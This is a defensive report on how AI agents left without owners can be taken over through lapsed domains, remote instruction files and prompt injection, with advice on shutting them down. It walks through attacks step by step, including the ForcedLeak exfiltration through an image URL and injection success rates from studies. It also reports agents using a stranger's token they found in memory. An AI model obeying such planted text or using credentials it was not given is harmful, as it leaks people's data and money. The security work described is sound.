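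The dependable remedy is to remove the old address from the application's registration. Microsoft warns that losing control of a single callback address can compromise the whole application, and advises keeping the list of addresses short. It also recommends that an administrator check every few months that each application's owners still work at the organization. PowerShell Gallery's *App registrations must not have dangling or abandoned domain redirect URIs*, an automated test for administrators, rates the risk from abandoned callback addresses as high and the effort of fixing them as low.

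Sophos suggests looking up every callback address in DNS and claiming any that no longer exist. This finds addresses that a stranger could take, but it misses those a stranger has already taken, because they still resolve normally. Somebody who knows which servers the company owns has to check the remaining addresses.

### ForcedLeak

The best-documented case of an expired domain exposing an AI agent's data involved Salesforce, even though the company had plenty of staff to manage its domains. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, told Salesforce that outsiders could extract customer data through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak and published it on 25 September.

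*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) follows Noma's account of the attack, which began with a web form that companies use to collect details of possible customers (leads). Anyone could fill it in, and the answers went into the company's customer database. Noma put instructions for the agent in the form's description field. This field accepted 42,000 characters, while the name and email fields allowed 80 at most, according to a copy of Noma's report in the forum post *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025).

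Nothing happened until an employee made an ordinary request for the agent to look at the new lead and answer its questions. The agent did this and also followed the instructions in the description. It collected other leads' email addresses from the database and added an image to its reply, with those email addresses written into the image's URL. To display the image, the employee's browser requested that URL, which sent the email addresses to the server named in it.

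The defence against this was a content security policy, a list of the only sites from which the browser could load images on Salesforce pages. But the list included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire. Noma bought it for $5 and received the email addresses on its own server.

Two faults made this possible. The agent treated text that a stranger had submitted in a form as an instruction, and the list still included a domain that Salesforce no longer owned. Noma's server would have received nothing if the agent had ignored the instructions, or if Salesforce had renewed the domain and so received the request itself.

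Noma says that the theft would have been impossible without a way around the list, which seems right, but the expired domain may not have been the only one. The list in Noma's report also allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com, where any AWS customer can rent storage. Noma didn't demonstrate that route, but an allowlist entry for a shared hosting service admits all of the service's customers, who don't have to wait for a domain to expire.

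Noma, which has an interest in a high score, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. The published accounts describe a demonstration and report no known theft by criminals. But the demonstration worked on a real product, and anyone could have bought the domain.

Salesforce first fixed its list of permitted destinations, according to *ForcedLeak*, a short analysis by the software developer Willison. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that it also regained the domain. From 8 September, it blocked agents from producing links to any outside address that the customer's administrators hadn't approved. These changes restrict where the data can go, but they don't stop an agent from following instructions in a form. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

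In August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had also announced that agents would ask a person to confirm certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce didn't connect this with ForcedLeak, and confirmation probably wouldn't have helped, because showing an image wasn't one of those actions. If an agent's owner is absent, nobody answers the confirmation request, so the action doesn't happen.

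The new list can go out of date, as the old one did. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators can approve every address under a domain with one wildcard, and that each entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system as well as its agents. If a customer approves a feedback form on a small supplier's site and the supplier later closes, the entry will stay until an administrator deletes it, and Salesforce can't renew the supplier's domain as it can its own.

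An agent without an owner could leak data with fewer faults than ForcedLeak needed. Salesforce's agent had no reason to contact my-salesforce-cms.com until Noma injected instructions to do so. If an agent already sends a customer list to a marketing company every week, whoever takes over that company's domain after it lapses can receive the list without any prompt injection.

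## Checking the websites and remote files an agent keeps reading

Helen's agent takes its exchange rates from a small site run by a retired accountant. Only the accountant gets the domain's renewal reminders and can renew it. If the accountant dies or loses interest, the domain can lapse and a stranger can register it a few weeks later. Nobody will tell Helen, and because the web address stays the same, her agent will keep reading the site as before. Bachu points out that agents have no built-in way to question whether someone has taken over a domain they trust.

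Helen has less control over the sites her agent reads than over anything else it trusts. She can tell the agent to stop reading a site, but if both she and the site's original owner are gone, the agent will keep reading whatever the new owner publishes.

### Data, triggers and instructions

The damage a stranger can do depends on how the agent uses the page. At present Helen's agent uses the rates only as data, copying the day's figure into a client's books. A false rate would produce a wrong entry, which somebody may catch at the end of the year, but no money would leave the business.

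A page is more dangerous if its content triggers an action. Suppose a French supplier bills Helen €1,000 a month, and her agent pays as soon as a website posts the exchange rate for the first of the month. At £0.86 to the euro, the agent sends £860. If a stranger posts a rate of £1.72 on the site, the agent sends £1,720, which is still under Helen's £2,000 cap. A prompt-injection filter would find nothing, because the page contains only a number and the agent is following Helen's own instructions.

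The riskiest thing for an agent to keep reading is a remote file it has been told to follow. A stranger who controls that file can make the agent do anything its tools and credentials allow, such as forwarding the whole mailbox, while a stranger who controls the rates page can only distort a task that Helen chose. The editable "constitution" in Shapira and colleagues' study was an instruction file of this kind.

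### Moltbook's instruction file

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people can only read. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. A week later it had more than 1.6 million agents, some of them simple spam bots, according to Kirk's (2026) Okta post *Agents run amok*.

An owner signed an agent up to Moltbook by sending it a link to a file on the site. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the file's instructions. The agent first saved several of the site's files on its own machine, then added an entry to the checklist that OpenClaw agents read at each routine wake-up. Under that entry, the agent was to fetch heartbeat.md from moltbook.com "and follow it" whenever at least four hours had passed since the last check.

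Willison remarked that people now had to hope that the site's owner would never turn on them and that nobody would hack the site. Knostic's *The mechanics behind Moltbook* says more bluntly, "Whoever controls the URL controls the agent." That is slightly overstated, since an agent might refuse a plainly harmful order and can't exceed its own access. But the user would have had little chance to step in. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), which audits add-on instructions for agents, found that new versions from the site overwrote the agent's local files, so the site could change the agent's core instructions without the user seeing the new text.

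A stranger could reach these agents without owning the site, because the agents also read each other's posts. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* calls the feed an "unauthenticated control plane", meaning a channel for orders that doesn't check who sends them. For a time, an outsider could also post under another agent's name. Kirk reports that the site had exposed a key to its database, which held the agents' API keys. Moltbook fixed this after at least two parties reported it.

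On 10 March, 41 days after the launch, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). An agent that joined on the first day and checked every four hours would by then have fetched the file almost 250 times. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. However, the site was still running late in the year.

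After the sale, every agent with that checklist entry began taking instructions from a different company, and its owner didn't have to agree or even know. An owner who followed the news could remove the entry, but if the owner was absent, the agent kept following the new company's instructions. Meta has a reputation to protect, and the accounts of the sale report no misuse of the file.

### Requests that continue for years

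If Meta closes Moltbook and lets the domain expire, some agents will probably keep requesting heartbeat.md. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* showed in 2025 that ordinary software keeps requesting files after the storage that held them is gone. watchTowr, a security company, searched for references to Amazon storage buckets that no longer existed. It found about 150 that had belonged to software projects, companies and governments, and registered them again under the same names. It then logged who requested which files, without sending anything harmful back.

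The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. The project cost a little over $400, including the logging. Requests came from government networks in the United States (including NASA's), Britain, Australia and several other countries, and from military networks, banks, universities, large companies and a major payment card network. The requests were for software updates, complete virtual machines and settings for the devices that let staff connect to a company network from outside.

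Some of the buckets had long been out of use. Houseparty, a social app, shut down in 2021, yet requests for the program or its updates still came from almost 3,000 IP addresses. Another bucket had held installers for Emscripten, a programming tool. The project removed that bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but people or programs were still requesting an installer nine years later.

The 8 million figure counts requests, so a small number of programs that send one every few minutes could account for many of them. watchTowr inferred who sent the requests from their IP addresses, and it had looked for buckets likely to have many users. It also sells a product that finds such weaknesses. Not every requester would have run a malicious file. But these caveats don't easily explain why several thousand machines were requesting updates to an app that had closed years earlier.

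Software doesn't have to be an AI agent to be exploited this way, but an agent would be easier to exploit in one respect. A stranger who takes over an abandoned update address has to supply a program that runs on the victim's machine, but needs to write only a few sentences of English for an agent that follows a remote file.

An agent can also depend on a domain that the agent's owner has never heard of. A content-delivery domain supplies parts of pages, such as images or scripts, to other companies' websites. Infoblox describes one that belonged to a marketing service and expired after a larger company bought the startup that ran the service. Major media sites still had the domain's addresses embedded in their pages, but the addresses returned nothing for years and apparently nobody noticed. In February 2026 a criminal group that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel registered the domain and began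 sending the sites' visitors to malware.

The media companies had kept their own domains, so checking only the news site's registration would have revealed nothing wrong. An agent that opens pages in a full browser loads the embedded parts just as a human visitor's browser does, but one that downloads only the article's text would probably have been unaffected.

### How often agents obey the pages they read

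An agent may obey instructions planted in a page that it should use only as data. Published success rates for these attacks range from below 1% to above 95%, largely because the tests gave attackers very different opportunities.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed instructions in unusual wording. Site operators had written about 80% of the instructions.

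The researchers then had 13 models summarise web pages in four different formats. They ran 5,200 trials, an average of 100 for each combination of model and format. Compliance with the planted instructions was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments. Presumably, models are more likely to ignore a sentence when the format marks it as a hidden comment. Owners can therefore give the agent the structured page instead of plain text.

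Those rates are low, but the attacks were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and many were generic messages to any machine that read them. A stranger who bought the accountant's domain to attack Helen's agent would put more effort into the instructions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition among people who did try hard. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which the accountant's successor wouldn't be able to do.

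The successor would have more time, though. If Helen's agent read the page daily and each reading had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones, so 84% is probably too high if the successor keeps posting similar text. But the successor could change the text every day, and with Helen gone, nobody would notice the failed attempts.

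Attackers can also learn from each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested planted instructions collected mostly from live websites. They succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. After the researchers revised them in response to the agent's behaviour, the success rate rose as high as 95.41%, though this was not typical. An outside attacker would get less feedback than the researchers did, but could still see from the site's visitor log whether the agent had followed a link planted on the page.

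The software around the model also affects these results. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several models inside several web agents and found that both the model and the surrounding program significantly affected security. Filtering pages before the model reads them and tying the agent's plan to its original goal both helped against attacks from websites. The researchers paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task, so that an agent that couldn't finish the task didn't count as secure. Their overall attack success rate of 32.55% covers malicious users and deceptive page designs as well as planted web text, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for planted text alone.

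All these figures concern text the agent was supposed to ignore. An agent told to follow heartbeat.md obeys it in normal operation, so a low injection rate does not protect against malicious instructions in that file.

### Checking the site's registration

Comparing creation dates, as for an email allowlist, works for websites too, and the same program can also compare registrants' names. However, Infoblox notes that privacy services often hide the registrant's name, and that a change of registrar doesn't necessarily mean a change of owner. Comparing creation dates would have missed Meta's purchase of Moltbook, because the sale wouldn't have changed the date. Neither comparison would have caught watchTowr's buckets, because their addresses all end in amazonaws.com, which belonged to Amazon throughout. To catch a case like the content-delivery domain, the program has to check every domain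 the page loads something from, and a news page may load from dozens.

Checking for outages is an easy way to get extra warning that a site may change hands. A lapsed generic domain normally stops working for weeks before a stranger can register it, so a site that has failed for a week should come off the agent's list until somebody has looked into it. As with email domains, this check should run daily, whether or not the agent does. It will miss a stranger who hacks the site or buys it while it is running, because neither causes an outage.

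### Pinned copies and signatures

Pinning means the agent uses a saved copy of a file that somebody has read and approved, instead of fetching the latest version. A separate program can periodically download the live file and compare its hash with the saved copy's. If the hashes differ, the agent keeps the old copy until a person approves the new one. The security warning on ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, a listing in a public registry of OpenClaw add-ons, recommends pinning or reviewing Moltbook's remote files. If the agent had used a pinned heartbeat.md, Moltbook's sale to Meta couldn't have changed its standing instructions.

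Pinning suits files that rarely change, but not a file of exchange rates, whose hash changes every day. It also covers only the pinned file. If an approved heartbeat.md directs the agent to read the latest posts, anyone can still write those posts. Somebody may also have disabled the check. watchTowr found that Homebrew, an installer for Mac programs, had previously fetched the tool GitUp from an abandoned bucket with the hash check disabled.

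Signed updates let a file change without a person approving each version. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and the agent checks it against a public key saved earlier. One of watchTowr's buckets had apparently held updates for a major antivirus company's Linux product, and installed copies were still requesting them. watchTowr couldn't have made them install a false update, because the Linux update tools check signatures. An encrypted connection to a website doesn't give this protection, because a domain's new owner can get a valid certificate for it.

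The signature has to cover everything the agent reads. Sparkle, an updater for Mac programs, checks that a new version comes from the same developer as the old one, but by default it doesn't check the file that announces the update. An attacker who controls that file can't install a program directly, but can use the release notes to ask the user to download one by hand. An agent that manages updates would read the same notes and might follow them.

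A signature also won't show that a business has been sold, because the buyer normally gets its signing key too. Few small websites sign anything, and the retired accountant almost certainly doesn't.

### Treating page text as data only

For the exchange rates, Helen could have a small conventional program fetch the page, extract the one number and pass only that to the agent. Instructions planted in the page would then never reach the model. This is a much stronger protection than telling the agent to treat web pages as data, which relies on the model to distinguish data from instructions.

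The method is harder to apply when the agent needs to read whole paragraphs. Willison considers Google DeepMind's CaMeL proposal the most promising approach to building a safer assistant. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan from the user's request before any outside text can influence it. In January 2026, ten months after the proposal appeared, he had not seen a convincing implementation. The method is useless for an instruction file, because an agent that treated heartbeat.md as data would have no reason to fetch it.

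Extracting the number also doesn't protect against a false one. Helen could have the program reject any rate more than 2% away from the previous day's, which would have stopped the £1,720 payment. But a stranger could raise the rate by 1% a day without triggering that check, and after 30 days it would be about 35% too high. Comparing the rate with one from a second site under different ownership would expose the drift within a few days.

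If a page fails any check Helen uses, the failure should stop the agent from using that page, because a warning sent to an absent owner has no effect. If the exchange-rate page failed, the books would have some gaps and a French supplier would be left waiting for payment.

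## Working out who can still act and what lapses first

Somebody has to log in and change something to close any of the gaps on Helen's list, and having the legal right to act doesn't give that person a login. Her card, server, domain and credentials will also stop working at different times, so the danger depends on which lapses first.

### Who is left

A co-administrator, a second person with full rights over the same account, is best placed to act because they can already log in. Some providers will also appoint one. On Google Workspace, Google's mail and office service for organisations, an ordinary user can ask to become an administrator if the existing one is unreachable. Google asks the user to prove control of the domain by adding a DNS record, which can take up to 24 hours to spread, and then tries to contact the current administrators. If they don't respond, Google promotes the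 user, though it doesn't state how long it waits. Nobody else has an account at Helen's business, so nobody could make this request.

An employer usually controls its work email system, which can be more useful for recovering an account than any legal document. If an employee opened a cloud account with a work address and then left, AWS (2019) advised the company to have its email administrator open the mailbox or forward a password-reset message. If the employee had used a personal address, the company had to ask them for the login. AWS said its support staff couldn't change an account's credentials for any reason, so the company could be locked out if the employee had died.

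A liquidator, who winds up a failed company, takes charge of its property but may need former staff to find the logins. The liquidator may also want to sell the domain to raise money for creditors. The buyer would then control the address the agent obeys, even though the domain never lapsed, so the liquidator should stop the agent before selling.

Providers can suspend an account and registrars can lock a domain, but they don't normally know that a customer has died, and they have good reason to distrust a caller who tells them so. Van Hove and colleagues phoned four helpdesks about their own test domains, knowing only what an outsider could find out, and none gave them access. The helpdesks asked for a copy of an identity card, a customer number or a call from the phone number on file. Before ringing the registrar, Helen's family should therefore look for her customer number and keep her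 phone contract active.

When a sole trader dies, the executor who settles their affairs is often the only person with a legal right to act. If there is no executor, or the executor doesn't know about the agent, the agent will run until a bill goes unpaid or a credential expires.

### What an executor can demand

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (RUFADAA, 2015) is a model law for US states to adopt. It lets an executor ask a provider to disclose what is in a dead person's account or to close the account. The executor sends a written request with the death certificate and proof of appointment. The provider may also ask for evidence that the account belonged to the dead person, or for a court's finding. It must comply within 60 days of receiving the papers, though each state can change that deadline. If it doesn't comply, the executor can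 go to court.

When an executor asks for disclosure, the provider chooses whether to give full access, partial access or only a copy of the records. A copy might show that a payment key exists, but the key would keep working. An executor who wants to stop an agent should therefore ask the provider to close the account.

The act restricts access to email more tightly. The executor can read messages only if the dead person consented or a court orders it. Otherwise the provider discloses a catalogue of who wrote to whom and when. A year of senders' addresses would probably still reveal Helen's registrar, cloud company and payment service.

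One clause lets a provider refuse a request if it knows of any lawful access to the account after the request arrived. The clause presumably protects living people from false reports of their death. But if Helen's agent is still running and opens her mailbox every half hour, the mail provider could take that as a sign she is alive. It is unclear whether access by a dead person's agent counts as lawful. The executor can avoid the question by stopping the agent's server before sending the request.

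The act also forbids executors to use their authority to impersonate the dead person, so an executor shouldn't email the agent in Helen's name to tell it to stop. Writing under their own name from another marshbooks.example address might work, since the agent obeys instructions from any address at that domain.

Executors have more freedom with a computer the dead person owned. If they have authority over the dead person's belongings, they may open files stored on the computer, and the act treats them as authorised users under state computer-crime law. The commission warns that federal courts may not agree. If the agent runs on a computer in Helen's office, the executor can unplug it, but stopping a rented server means dealing with the cloud company.

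RUFADAA doesn't cover an employer's accounts that an employee used for work, so a dead employee's family can't use it to stop a work agent. It doesn't cover liquidators either, but it does cover people who manage the affairs of someone incapacitated. A court-appointed conservator with general authority over that person's property can ask a provider to suspend an account for good cause, which suits an owner who may recover.

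The commission's first model, from 2014, gave executors the same access to digital property as to physical property, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2015). Industry groups resisted it, and by mid-2015 only Delaware had passed a version. Under Delaware's law, as published by CounselStack, an executor may access the catalogue of messages and "any other digital account or digital asset", and may read messages where federal law allows the provider to disclose them. The request must include a certified copy of the executor's letters of appointment. This wording suits an agent better than RUFADAA's because an executor needs to get into an account to revoke a single key.

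Helen lives in Britain, and RUFADAA covers only users who lived in a state that adopted it. Her executor would have to rely on British law and on each provider's own procedure.

### Providers' own procedures

There are two ways to get into a dead user's account on Heroku, which hosts applications. If the user registered with a company email address, the company's IT staff can restore that address and reset the password, which could take minutes. Anyone else needs a court order that identifies the account and names them as its rightful inheritor, and has to wait for the court to issue it.

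GitHub considers requests from next of kin, a successor named in advance, and other authorised people, who may include a collaborator or business partner. It may ask for photo identification, the death certificate and proof of authority. It gives no deadline for its answer.

Naming a successor in advance helps only if the successor gets the right powers. GitHub's successors can't log in to the account and can only archive or transfer its public code, according to WP Tavern's *GitHub Adds Account Successors Feature*. On GitLab, a successor can get permanent, full access to the account, according to GitLab's *Designate an account succession beneficiary*. That access could let the successor revoke the dead user's access tokens, which a GitHub successor couldn't do.

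Google can also reset a Workspace administrator's password for someone who controls the domain. The person adds a DNS record, and if Google finds it straight away, they can choose a new password immediately. The attempt fails if Google can't find the record within 48 hours. Google says elsewhere that DNS changes can take up to 72 hours to take effect, though they are usually much faster, so an executor might have to try twice. This method stops working once the domain expires and its DNS is turned off.

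An executor who controls the domain can therefore get into some accounts within a few days. One who has to rely on legal papers must wait for a court to issue them, and may then wait another 60 days or more.

### From the payment card to the keys

Helen's card pays the cloud company for her server and the registrar for her domain. The domain's DNS records direct her email, including password-reset links for her accounts with the model, accounting and payment providers. She creates and revokes the agent's keys in those accounts. If she cancels the card, the domain can lapse, and many months later a stranger can register it, receive the reset links and take control of the accounts.

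Providers accept email as proof of identity because they often have little else to go on. AWS, for example, lets the root user, the login with full control of an account, reset a lost password by email. If the address no longer exists, AWS advises the domain's owner in *Troubleshoot issues with the root user* to restore it or set up a catch-all, which collects mail sent to any missing address on the domain. A stranger who registers the domain after it lapses can do the same. A catch-all would also collect the bills and notices that companies still send to Helen, showing the stranger which services she used.

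Helen's account page lets her both revoke payment keys and create new ones. If her executor revokes every key but leaves the account open under her marshbooks.example address, a stranger who later registers the domain may be able to reset the password, lock the executor out and issue a new key. To prevent this, the executor would also need to close the account or move it to another address.

Until the domain lapses, an executor who controls its email can also use it to reset Helen's passwords and then revoke her keys, where the law and the provider's terms allow it. This alone justifies renewing the domain for another year.

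Two-factor login gives less protection if account recovery also relies on email. Any account active on PyPI since the start of 2024 has a second factor, but an attacker who controls the email address could try account recovery instead. PyPI warns that it may then ask for proof through the user's other services. If those use the same email address, the attacker's request could look legitimate.

A company that manages its AWS accounts centrally can also leave individual accounts with no root password and no way to recover one by email. An administrator can later allow recovery for an account, and according to AWS, anyone with access to the root user's inbox can then reset the password. The administrator should check who controls that inbox before allowing recovery.

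### What happens after Helen's death

Suppose Helen dies on day 0 and her executor cancels her card on day 60. The domain expires on day 200. Under the 35 to 80 day rule for generic domains, a stranger could register it sometime between day 235 and day 280.

In one version, the same card pays for everything. The next hosting bill fails, and the cloud company suspends Helen's account on day 90. If it follows AWS's rules for unpaid bills, it closes the account on day 120, and on day 180 it deletes the contents and makes the closure permanent. The agent stops on day 90, or earlier if the model provider cuts off access first. That is at least 145 days before a stranger could register the domain.

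The payment and accounting keys stay valid after the agent stops. A stranger who registered the domain on day 235 could not give orders to the stopped agent, but could still try to reset the passwords on Helen's accounts.

The suspension also makes the executor's work harder. Customers can't delete anything in a suspended AWS account, and on day 180 the executor would lose the files that show which keys the agent held. Paying the overdue bill in full by credit card automatically restores AWS's services within minutes, which could restart the agent. An executor who pays in order to read the files should revoke the agent's keys first.

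In the other version, Helen paid for the server and mailbox in advance until day 400 and left enough credit with the model provider to last as long. Cancelling the card on day 60 has no visible effect, and the agent keeps paying bills. By day 235 it could have spent more than £15,000 under its £2,000 monthly cap without any attacker. If a stranger registers the domain that day, the agent will run for another 165 days, or another 120 if the domain's release comes on day 280. If her brother's company pays for the server, mailbox and model along with its own, the agent may run indefinitely.

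The stranger's order can reach Helen's agent only if her old mail account is still open and mail for the lapsed domain arrives there again, because the agent reads a mailbox on that domain. An agent that takes orders through a mailbox on a different domain would be easier to reach, because that mailbox would have kept working after the lapse.

### The general condition for a takeover

A stranger can take over an agent through a lapsed name only if the agent still has hosting, model access and the credentials it needs to receive and carry out an order. A payment key, for instance, is useless to the stranger once the executor has closed the bank account behind it.

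period of exposure = earliest end of (hosting, model access, useful credentials) − day the stranger gets the name

If the card pays for everything, the result is 90 − 235 = −145 days, so there is no exposure. With prepaid hosting, the exposure is 400 − 235 = 165 days. Paying for hosting in advance therefore increases the risk unless the owner pays for the domain even further ahead.

A positive result doesn't mean a takeover will happen. The stranger has to learn that the agent exists, and the agent has to keep trusting the domain and obey the order.

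With hosting prepaid until day 400, either renewing the domain or revoking the agent's access to the mailbox would break the chain. The table shows what the executor could do on each date.

| Date | Renewing the domain | Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 59 | Helen's card can still pay | Reset her mail password through a recovery phone or second address, or ask the provider |
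| Days 60 to 199 | Needs another card | As before |
| Day 200 until deletion, between days 200 and 245 | Late renewal through the registrar | Email on the domain stops, so other accounts' reset links no longer arrive; use the mail provider's procedure or the agent's server |
| The next 30 days | Redemption through the same registrar, at a higher price | As above |
| The last 5 days before release | Impossible | As above |
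| After release, from between days 235 and 280 | Only if nobody else has registered it | As above, but a stranger may act first |

Renewing the domain for a year would move its expiry from day 200 to day 565, well after the agent stops on day 400. If her brother's company pays for the hosting, one renewal only postpones the problem.

Revoking access to the mailbox immediately stops orders by email, but the agent would still pay its scheduled bills, and Helen's other accounts would still depend on the domain. If the executor can reach the server, switching it off is better because that stops the payments too.

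Legal requests need an early start. If RUFADAA's 60-day limit applied, a provider would have to receive complete papers by day 175 for its answer to fall due by day 235. A registrar that auctions expired domains could leave even less time. At GoDaddy, for example, a bid can block renewal from day 230.

### Documented cases

No one has documented a case of a stranger taking over an ownerless AI agent by registering its owner's lapsed domain. Each step has occurred separately, though, and criminals already use lapsed domains to take over people's accounts.

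popey (2026), in *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains*, describes attacks on the Snap Store, where developers publish programs for Linux computers. The attackers looked for developers whose email domains had lapsed, registered the domains and reset the developers' passwords. They then sent existing users an update that stole access to their cryptocurrency. The author, a former employee of the company that runs the store, identified two such domains and thinks there are more.

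The closest parallel to an ownerless agent is a dormant account on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. On 14 May 2026, somebody used it to publish three malicious versions of the node-ipc package, which collected passwords and cloud credentials from the machines that ran them. *node-ipc Compromised* (Carta, 2026) reports that the account had published nothing for 1,476 days but could still release new versions. The account's contact address was on the domain of a software company that seems to have closed, and somebody had recently re-registered that domain and set up email on it.

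Carta thinks that the attacker reset the account's password by email but writes, "We did not observe the password reset." A stolen login is also possible. The sources disagree about when the domain was re-registered. Carta gives 10 March, while a security executive cited by The Hacker News (2026) gives 7 May, a week before the attack. Carta's company makes a monitoring tool that warned its customers about the account on 29 April. If the later date is right, a defender could still have bought the domain on 29 April.

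The executive also reported that the domain had expired on 10 January 2025. Under the usual rules, it would have become available by the end of March 2025, so apparently nobody took it for at least 11 months. So Helen's executor shouldn't assume the danger has passed if nobody registers marshbooks.example in the first few weeks after its release.

The evidence involving AI more directly is less complete. Ayrey used a defunct company's domain to get into former employees' ChatGPT accounts, but he didn't take over a running agent. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent obeyed an impostor while its real owner was still around. ForcedLeak used an expired domain to receive data from an agent, but Salesforce was still there to fix the flaw.

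Two reports from autumn 2026 concern web addresses that agents might read. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026) describes 36 addresses on dead domains where an attacker could plant commands for AI agents, but notes that nobody has proved any mass compromise. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that example domains named in 349 sets of add-on instructions for agents redirected some visitors to scams. Neither report describes an attacker taking over an agent whose owner had gone.

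The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Nobody would be there to notice the takeover of an ownerless agent, and a payment within Helen's monthly cap would look much like an ordinary bill. Personal agents also became popular only in early 2026, and a stranger couldn't buy Helen's domain until nearly eight months after her death, so few agents may have reached that stage yet. But a criminal who can reset the password on a payment account doesn't need to find an agent and persuade it to pay, so takeovers of agents may stay rarer than takeovers of the accounts behind them.

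## Shutting down an agent whose owner is gone, and checking that it is shut down

Suppose Helen's executor has the authority to act, can log in to her accounts and has the full list of what the agent holds and trusts. Switching off the server would stop the agent within a minute, but the payment key would still work, the supplier would keep sending clients' receipts, and the domain would still lapse on day 200. The executor has to deal with each of these separately, and the order matters because some steps remove access that other steps need.

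### The order of work

1. Renew marshbooks.example and any other domain the accounts depend on. The executor will need password-reset emails on that domain for most of the later steps. Renewal also has a deadline that nobody can extend, and it gives the agent no new powers.
2. Stop the triggers and the spending. Copy the agent's files, pause its scheduled jobs, stop the program and lower the payment cap to zero. This comes before revocation because an agent that loses one credential while running may try another. In the *Whose Credential Is It?* experiment, all seven agents used a stranger's token that they found in memory.
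3. Revoke the OAuth grants at the issuer, which for the mailbox means the mail provider's page of connected apps. Deleting the refresh token from Helen's server would leave any other copy working.
4. Delete the API keys in each provider's account, then check the list of keys again in case an old key created a new one before it stopped working.
5. Remove the subscriptions at the sending services, such as the supplier's webhook. Only then delete the DNS records that point to the server and give up its address. In the opposite order, receipts could go to whoever claims the address next.
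6. Clear the allowlists. Entries in the agent's own settings could return with a restored backup, and other agents on the same platform may share them. Other companies may also have lists that accept messages from Helen's domain, and those entries will outlast her registration.
7. Delete the agent's identity, meaning its registration with the mail provider and any user account that Helen created for it.

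If a stranger already controls the domain or is giving the agent orders, the executor should stop the agent before doing anything else.

Dropping the domain while an account is still open under Helen's old address can undo the executor's work. A stranger who registers the domain may be able to get into the account and replace a key the executor deleted.

Switching off the server while its keys remain valid is a harder mistake to notice, because the agent's activity stops. The keys may still be in a backup, in the cloud company's saved copy of the disk or on a former assistant's laptop, and anyone who has them can use them without the agent. Somebody who restores the backup to look up an old invoice could also restart the agent. If the executor has deleted the disk, that may also have deleted the client secret needed to revoke the mailbox grant by the standard method.

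### Revoking access and removing the identity

An identity is a service's record of an agent, including its name, owner, permissions and groups. A credential lets the agent prove that it is the one in the record. If an administrator revokes only the credential, the record and its permissions remain, so anyone who can manage the account can issue a new credential with the same permissions. Once the administrator deletes the record, nobody can issue a new credential for it.

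South writes that when a company retires an agent, it is "not enough to simply revoke its current credentials". The OpenID Foundation paper recommends formally deleting the agent using SCIM, a standard companies use to create, change and remove accounts across many applications. A proposed extension, which was experimental when the paper appeared in October 2025, would give each agent its own SCIM record. Deleting that record would remove the agent's identity, and the deletion would have to reach every connected system.

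A SCIM deletion affects only the applications connected to the SCIM system. If an employee created a payment key by hand in an unconnected account, the key would still work, so a company has to revoke credentials as well as delete the identity. A sole trader like Helen probably has no SCIM system, and her executor would have to delete each registration separately.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), several national cybersecurity agencies also recommend that a company should keep a trusted register of its agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are actually running, and deny access to any agent or key not on it. Removing an agent's entry could then block even a forgotten key. However, it is safer to disable the entry at the start of the shutdown and delete it at the end. Services that don't consult the register would still accept the agent's keys, and deleting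 the entry early would leave no record of what those keys were for.

### What a confirmation proves

By this stage the executor may have received many success messages. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares what such messages establish with what they leave uncertain.

| Confirmation | What it proves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The task's service accepted a cancellation | It changed the task's status or tried to | Work already under way or passed to others |
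| The agent's program exited | One program stopped | Jobs, triggers and credentials on other systems |
| The issuer revoked a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials made from it, and work a service has already accepted |
| One service has nothing outstanding | That service has closed its own work | Messages on their way from other services |

Agent software often attempts to cancel a task without guaranteeing that it will stop. A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, attempts a cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed", according to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026). *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses the term "orphan" for work that continues after a cancellation, and traces the problem back forty years to programs that called other machines.

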